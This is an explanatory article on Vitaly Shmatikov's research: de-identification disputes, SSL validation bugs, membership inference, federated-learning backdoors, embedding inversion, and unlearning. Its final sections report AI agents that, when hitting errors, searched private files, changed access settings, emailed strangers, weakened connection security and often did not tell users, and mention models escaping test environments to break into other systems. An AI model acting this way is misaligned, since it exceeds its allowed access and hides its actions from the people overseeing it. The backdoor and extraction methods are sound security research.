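De-identification means removing or blurring details so that nobody can tell whom a record describes. Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro defended it in a 2014 report for ITIF. They pointed out that the Netflix study had identified only two of 480,189 subscribers, or 0.0004%. In one example, replacing full birth dates with the month and year cut the share of uniquely identifiable people from 63% to 4.2%. They cited a set of insurance claims released for another contest, the Heritage Health Prize, as a model of good practice. The experts who prepared that data estimated the chance of re-identifying a person at 0.84%.

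Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied to these points one by one in *No silver bullet*. They called the 0.0004% figure a misreading of a proof of concept. If a video shows how to defeat a car's security system, it makes little sense to say only one car in a million is at risk. The figure also uses the wrong denominator, because the study compared the Netflix data with only a few dozen IMDb users, not with a named list of all 480,189 subscribers.

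The organizers of the health data contest had hired Narayanan to attack the data. The 0.84% estimate assumed, among other things, that an attacker wouldn't know whether a patient's heart attack came before or after a broken arm. Narayanan assumed instead that the attacker knew the year of each visit, and the share of patients at risk rose to as much as 12.5%. He concluded that such estimates depend too much on arbitrary assumptions to be worth making.

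That criticism also applies to his own figure and to the 99% in the Netflix study, which holds only if the attacker knows eight ratings. Narayanan also admitted he knew of no large public source that would make an attack on the health data practical, and thought the team had prepared the data as well as anybody could.

ITIF (2014) replied two days later that researchers regularly share de-identified survey data, and that there was no evidence of anyone routinely re-identifying it. It also cited the secret ballot as an example. This is probably the best argument for de-identification, since the benefits of sharing data are visible and there are few known victims. But an employer or data broker who secretly identifies someone has little reason to announce it, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence. A ballot paper also reveals far less about a voter than years of film ratings do about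 a subscriber.

The two sides disagreed less about detailed data than their tone suggests. Cavoukian and Castro accepted that there was no known standard for de-identifying records of people's movements, and that some detailed data might need strict legal agreements about who can use it. Narayanan and Felten replied that most interesting data is now this detailed. The average Netflix customer in the data set had 213 ratings, each with a date. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of location records.

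Shmatikov and Narayanan conceded in 2019 that de-identification can "keep honest people honest", for instance by making it less tempting for employees to look up somebody they know. They also noted that privacy law, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, still gave de-identification substantial weight. The technical argument about rich data has largely been settled in their favor, but the legal question of who has to prove that a release is safe remains open.

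### Secure connections to the wrong server

At Stanford, Shmatikov had looked for flaws in the design of SSL, the protocol that protects web connections. At Texas, he studied how programmers used it. When a program opens an SSL connection, the server sends a certificate, a signed document that ties its public key to a name such as paypal.com. The program must check that the certificate is backed by an authority it trusts and that it names the server the program meant to reach. A program that skips the second check will accept a valid certificate issued for any other name.

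Browsers had improved at this after years of attacks and repairs. Many other programs had not, as Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues found in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012). The team included Jana and Shmatikov at Texas and the cryptographer Dan Boneh at Stanford. They tampered with address lookups on their test network so that programs connected to the team's own server, which offered three certificates:

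- one that the server had signed itself, with the right name
- one that the server had signed itself, with the wrong name
- a genuine certificate from a trusted authority, but for the team's own domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us

A correct program rejects all three. If a program accepted any of them, the team studied its code to find out why.

The paper's overview lists about 30 programs and libraries that failed. They include Chase's mobile banking app for Android, the instant messengers Trillian and AIM, tools for managing Amazon's cloud, and code that online shops used to send card details to Amazon and PayPal. Someone running a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot could have collected Chase customers' passwords. These products were well known, but the list doesn't show what share of all programs had such bugs.

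Most of the SSL libraries themselves worked, but programmers had misunderstood the settings. For example, in cURL, a popular tool for transferring data, the option for checking the server's name had to be set to 2. Amazon's programmers set it to "true", which sounds right, but the computer converts "true" to 1, and at that setting cURL only checked that the certificate contained some name. PayPal had switched off all checks in one of its payment libraries, and the repair it released in April 2012 contained the same mistake as Amazon's code.

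Georgiev and colleagues called cURL's interface "almost perversely bad". cURL's Daniel Stenberg (2012), in a message headed *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, called this a "charming remark" and thought this one option was the only reason for it. He may well have been right, but the option was enough to expose payments through two of the best-known companies on the internet. In a review for the technology news site LWN, Jake Edge (2012) partly blamed the programs' developers, who should have run such tests themselves.

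Fixes also spread slowly. Version 4 of Apache HttpClient, a widely used Java library, added the missing name check, but several years later some popular software still included version 3. The new check had a bug that made it reject some valid certificates.

Testing with three certificates and then reading code by hand is slow and can't cover all the strange certificates a library might encounter. In the "frankencerts" paper of 2014, Shmatikov, Jana, Chad Brubaker, Baishakhi Ray and Sarfraz Khurshid automated the testing and applied it to the SSL implementations themselves. Frankencerts are artificial certificates assembled from parts of real ones. The team gave the same frankencert to different implementations and compared the results. If one implementation accepts it and another rejects it, at least one of them probably has a bug, so the team didn't have to work out in advance whether each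 certificate should be accepted.

### Students and colleagues

Narayanan was at Stanford by 2011 and at Princeton by 2014, when he wrote the reply to Cavoukian and Castro with his colleague Edward Felten. He kept working on the subject he had started with Shmatikov, and his Princeton publication list, *De-anonymization*, includes later papers on identifying people from their web browsing, cryptocurrency payments and DNA. Jana went to Columbia University, where his computer science department pages include a citation for the 2012 paper by Georgiev and colleagues.

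Martin Georgiev, the first author of that paper, was also at Texas and wrote with Shmatikov until 2016. Shmatikov also wrote frequently in these years with Justin Brickell, on privacy, and Sooel Son, on security flaws in web applications. His work with Brickell included a 2008 paper on how much anonymization reduces the usefulness of data.

At Texas, Shmatikov collaborated especially often with his colleague Emmett Witchel. dblp lists five joint projects between 2007 and 2018, most of them about building systems that protect privacy. The first was a way to diagnose software problems remotely without exposing the user's data. Others dealt with large-scale data processing and mobile apps, and the last, Chiron, dealt with machine learning as a commercial service.

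## The security of machine learning at Cornell Tech

Shmatikov turned to machine learning at about the time he moved to New York. When he and Reza Shokri published *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (Shokri and Shmatikov, 2015), Shokri was at Texas and Shmatikov already listed Cornell's New York address. They looked for a way to train one model on data that its owners won't show each other. For example, several hospitals may each have too few patients to train a good model but be unable to pool their records.

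### Training together without pooling data

The models are neural networks, which consist of a long list of numbers called parameters. During training, the computer shows the network some examples, measures its errors and works out how to change each parameter to make the errors smaller. Shokri and Shmatikov proposed sharing these changes instead of the examples. Each hospital downloads some of the current parameters from a server, trains on its own records and uploads a selection of the resulting changes (Jayaraman, 2017). The approach assumes that different data sets affect different parameters, so a hospital can benefit from the others' data even if everyone shares only a little.

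The records never leave the hospital, but the uploaded changes depend on them and so might reveal something about them. Shokri and Shmatikov therefore suggested protecting the uploads with differential privacy, which in practice means adding random noise.

Three years later, Shmatikov helped show that the concern was justified. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who joins the training as an ordinary participant. He saves a copy of the joint model after every round. He then subtracts each copy from the next and removes his own contribution, which leaves the combined update of all the other participants. If there is only one other participant, the result is exactly that participant's update.

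In many text models, a participant's update changes only the entries for words that occur in the participant's data, so it reveals those words. To infer less obvious properties, the attacker needs auxiliary information, namely his own examples with and without the property, to learn how it affects an update.

In one experiment, the participants trained a model to guess people's gender from the places they had visited. The attacker could tell whether a specific person's location profile was in the training data, with no misses and almost no false positives. In another, the participants trained a model to judge whether reviews of doctors were positive, and the attacker inferred the doctor's specialty with perfect accuracy. Neural networks pick up features they were not supposed to learn, such as a person's identity or a doctor's specialty.

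Sharing only a fraction of the changes, as the 2015 system does, did not effectively stop the attacks. Differential privacy that hides the presence of any single record limits membership inference, but the attacker can still learn facts about a whole group of records. Hiding a participant's entire contribution would limit all of these attacks, but it takes much more noise. When Melis and colleagues tried it, the joint model never became usable. The method they used is meant for thousands of participants.

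The attacks on images worked less well with more than about a dozen participants, although the attacker could still identify many review writers among 30. A small group of institutions, as in the hospital example, leaks the most and has the fewest workable defenses. Even where differential privacy works, it reduces accuracy. In 2019 Shmatikov published a paper with Eugene Bagdasaryan and Omid Poursaeed on how this loss falls unevenly on different groups.

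### Was this record in the training data?

A finished model can leak too. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that Maria's record was in the training data also learns that she has the disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed how an outsider could find this out just by sending the model queries. The attack has five steps:

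1. The attacker gathers or invents records similar to those in the target's training data.
2. He uses them to train several imitations of the target, called shadow models, if possible with the same commercial service. He knows which records each of them has seen.
3. He queries each shadow model with records it has seen and records it hasn't, and notes how confident it is in each possible answer.
4. He trains another model to tell the two kinds of response apart.
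5. He queries the target with Maria's record and gives the response to this last model, which decides whether the target has seen the record before.

The attack works because models often behave differently on records from their training data than on new ones, just as a student who has memorized last year's exam answers those questions quickly and confidently but struggles with new ones. Researchers call this overfitting.

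Shokri and colleagues tested models they had trained with Google's and Amazon's services. The table gives some of their results for Google, published in 2017. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that really were members. Half the test records were members, so guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Precision of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
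| Sorting shoppers into 2 types | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Sorting shoppers into 20 types | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Sorting shoppers into 100 types | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Predicting a hospital patient's main procedure | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Predicting income from census data | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |

The attack failed where the model did about equally well on its training data and on new data, and worked best where the gap was large. But overfitting doesn't fully explain the leaks. For the 100 shopper types, Google's model did better on new data than Amazon's, yet it leaked more. The attack's median precision across the types was 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's in its default setting.

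An attacker without any real data could still invent shoppers' records by trial and error, keeping those that the target model classified confidently. This took an average of 156 queries per record. The paper's summary gives the attack's accuracy in this case as 90%, but that figure is again precision, and the attack found only 53% of the members.

The even split between members and non-members also makes the attack look better than it is. For the 100 shopper types, the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members. Only 10,000 of the 197,324 shoppers in the full data set were in the training data. An attacker who tested everyone at the same rates would correctly flag about 9,900 people and wrongly flag about 12,900, so most of the people flagged would be non-members. A more informative test would measure how many members an attack can find while almost never flagging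 anyone else.

But the attack turned out to be easier than the first version suggested. *ML-Leaks* (2018) replaced the many shadow models with one and didn't require knowing how the target was built. According to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), flagging every record on which the target is very confident works nearly as well as training an attack model.

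The most practical defense is to reduce overfitting. On a shopping model that the team trained itself, a standard technique for doing this cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77% and raised the model's accuracy on new data from 66% to 72%. Applying it more strongly brought the attack close to guessing but lowered the model's accuracy to 63%. The model for hospital patients lost much more accuracy, falling from 55% to 35%. Shokri and colleagues thought companies selling such services should warn their customers about leaks and consider the risk of leaks when choosing a model.

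These percentages don't carry over to today's large language models, which train on far more text and usually see most of it only a few times. That leaves less room for the overfitting that made the 2017 attack so successful. The basic question still matters to anyone who wonders whether a company has used their writing. Congzheng Song, a co-author of both the 2016 and 2018 papers, turned membership inference into a tool for answering it in a 2019 paper with Shmatikov, *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*.

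### What counts as a leak

Any useful model reveals something about people, including those whose data it wasn't trained on. If a model shows that a visible trait is associated with a genetic disease, anyone can apply that finding to a stranger with the trait. Shokri and colleagues therefore defined a leak as what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

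This definition excludes some well-known attacks, including model inversion, which reconstructs what a typical member of a class looks like. A paper on model inversion by Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart, Shmatikov's colleague at Cornell Tech, won an ACM SIGSAC test-of-time award in 2025, as did *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*. Melis and colleagues argued that the result of model inversion resembles the training data only if all members of the class look alike, as when each class in a face recognition model is one person. This is a fair limit on what the attack proves, but in that case the attack can still reconstruct a person's face.

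Ristenpart also worked on stealing the models themselves. University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award* (2026) describes his 2016 paper on recovering a model's confidential parameters by querying it. An attacker learns more from each query when the interface reveals more about how the model arrived at its answer. Ristenpart wrote *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* with Song and Shmatikov in 2017.

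### One participant among thousands

Federated learning extends the hospital idea to thousands or millions of phones, for example to train the keyboard feature that suggests the next word. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random group of phones. Each phone trains the model on what its owner has typed and sends back the changes, which the server averages.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, examined what a dishonest participant could do to the joint model. Because the changes from all the phones are averaged, a participant who sends a large enough change can outweigh everyone else. Similarly, if nine people report 0 and a tenth reports 100, the average is 10, and the tenth person can raise it as high as he likes by reporting a larger number. This attack is easiest late in training, when the honest changes are small and largely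 cancel out. The dishonest participant can then effectively replace the joint model with his own.

The attacker's model can perform its normal task just as well and still contain a backdoor, so ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal it. In one experiment, the joint model was trained to recognize objects in photos, and the attacker wanted it to label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. After a single round with one attacker, the joint model mislabeled almost all of those cars, with no loss of accuracy on other photos. The effect faded gradually as honest participants continued training.

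The second experiment used posts by about 83,000 Reddit users. The attacker wanted the model to suggest a word of his choice, such as a brand name, at the end of a certain sentence. Controlling eight participants was enough to succeed half the time on average. The older method, in which dishonest participants train normally on corrupted data, needed at least 50 times as many. The introduction to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* gives the number as 400, while the results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000.

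The server cannot easily stop the attack by inspecting what each phone sends. The work with Melis had shown that these updates leak private information, so newer systems encrypt them and let the server see only the total, which protects honest users but also hides the attacker. Even without encryption, unusual updates are hard to reject, because federated learning is supposed to learn from people with unusual data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also built a version of the attack that got past the detectors they tried. Limiting each participant's influence through differential privacy helped somewhat, but made the joint model less accurate.

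Researchers disagree about how likely such an attack is in practice. In the photo experiment, only the attacker had pictures of the chosen cars. The joint model loses the backdoor faster when honest phones hold similar pictures. Sun (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, therefore gave honest participants correctly labeled examples of the attacker's target. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes replacing the whole model as highly effective but less realistic in working systems. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had anticipated such doubts, arguing that a security hole is dangerous even if an attacker can't use it every time, and that nobody can guarantee that millions of phones are all honest.

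Bagdasaryan, who now spells his name Bagdasarian, kept working with Shmatikov on backdoors. dblp lists a 2022 paper on language models that produce propaganda and a 2024 one on testing and improving resistance to backdoors. In 2021, Song, Roei Schuster, Eran Tromer and Shmatikov studied the related danger that someone could corrupt the training data of code-completion tools.

### Recovering text from embeddings

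Many companies let a language model look things up in their documents. To find the relevant ones, software turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the embedding in a database that another company may run. That company receives only the numbers, which look meaningless.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John X. Morris, Volodymyr Kuleshov, Alexander Rush and Shmatikov showed that text can often be recovered from its embedding. They assumed an attacker who has an embedding and can use the software that produced it. There are far too many possible texts to embed each one until one matches, so the team trained one model to guess the text and another to correct the guess. The program embeds the guess, compares the result with the target and uses the difference to revise the text. It repeats this up to 50 times,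 keeping several promising versions as it goes.

The program's first guess was almost never exactly right, but after the corrections it recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. A token is a word or part of one, so these passages were roughly two dozen words long. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) rightly calls this the strongest of the reported settings. With OpenAI's embeddings, the rate was 61% for passages of about 32 tokens. It was only 8% for passages averaging 81 tokens, though even then the program got most of the individual words.

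Even an imperfect leak can do harm. On short extracts from hospital notes, the program recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of patients' full names. The names were invented, because the hospital had removed the real ones before releasing the notes. Morris and colleagues concluded that companies should protect embeddings as carefully as the original text. This advice is sensible for short passages such as messages or search queries, though the evidence for long documents is weaker.

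Adding a little random noise to the embeddings offers some protection. In one test, it made searches only 2% worse and cut the score for recovered text to 13% of its original value. The attacker in that test hadn't adapted to the noise, and one that had might do better.

Morris and Shmatikov later tried to recover the instructions given to a language model. Their first method used the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. In a 2024 paper with Collin Zhang, they used the model's outputs instead.

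### Can a model forget?

People may want their data removed from a model that was trained on it. Training a new model without the data would work but is very expensive for large models. "Machine unlearning" tries to get the same result by modifying the existing model. Shmatikov is one of 35 authors of a December 2024 paper on the subject, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, along with A. Feder Cooper, Katherine Lee and legal scholars such as James Grimmelmann and Mark Lemley. As its subtitle indicates, the paper is meant for policymakers as well as researchers.

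"Forgetting" can mean two things. A company can stop its model from printing a passage while the parameters still contain traces of it. It can also remove every copy of the passage from the training data, but the model may still produce something very similar from summaries and quotations elsewhere. A law that only requires a model to forget would leave it unclear which of these a company has to fix.

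### Helpful agents

Shmatikov's recent work includes research on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer or the web. His 2025 paper with Triedman and Jha is about attacks on groups of these agents.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied agents with no attacker present. They gave the agents ordinary tasks and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a web page that no longer exists. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs with errors, the agent did something the researchers considered a medium or serious risk. Some agents searched through unrelated private files, and others changed access settings or emailed strangers. In half of these cases, the agent didn't tell the user.

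In one case, while the team was still setting up the study, an agent was supposed to fetch a text file from a researcher's website, but the file didn't exist. The agent guessed at other addresses, found the researcher's account on the code-sharing site GitHub and read every text file there. One of them was a well-known safety test that included requests for help building a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account used to run the agent, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

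The 64.9% figure is less reliable than this story. A language model did the sorting, using categories and guidelines that the researchers had reviewed. Some of the categories are debatable. In one task, the computer was set up to grant administrator rights without a password, and an agent that uses them is arguably doing what the owner allows. The figure also depends on the mix of errors. With GPT-5, each of the four main agent programs made 228 runs with errors, and 120 of those involved missing web pages.

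The design of the agent program also matters a great deal. When all four programs ran on GPT-5, one snooped around the web in 83 of the 120 missing-page runs and another in none. The second program, however, weakened the security of its connections in 37 runs, the kind of mistake Shmatikov had found in human programmers' code in 2012.

Jha and colleagues conclude that agents are "insufficiently constrained in how to recover when impeded by errors". They think more capable models are generally more inventive at getting around obstacles and less safe when deciding whether to stop. Giving the models more time to think did not reduce the problem. Shmatikov presented the work in a keynote at an AI security conference in June 2026. Stanford Security Lab (2026) lists the keynote under the paper's subtitle, "The Road to Hell Is Paved with Helpful Agents".

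Bagdasarian, now a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Emiliano De Cristofaro, who worked on the 2018 paper with Melis, signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* in October 2026. Both are former co-authors of Shmatikov's. The letter followed several incidents in which AI models escaped from poorly secured test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. It asks developers to keep models with hacking abilities off the internet by default, and calls for an international body to set standards and record such failures.
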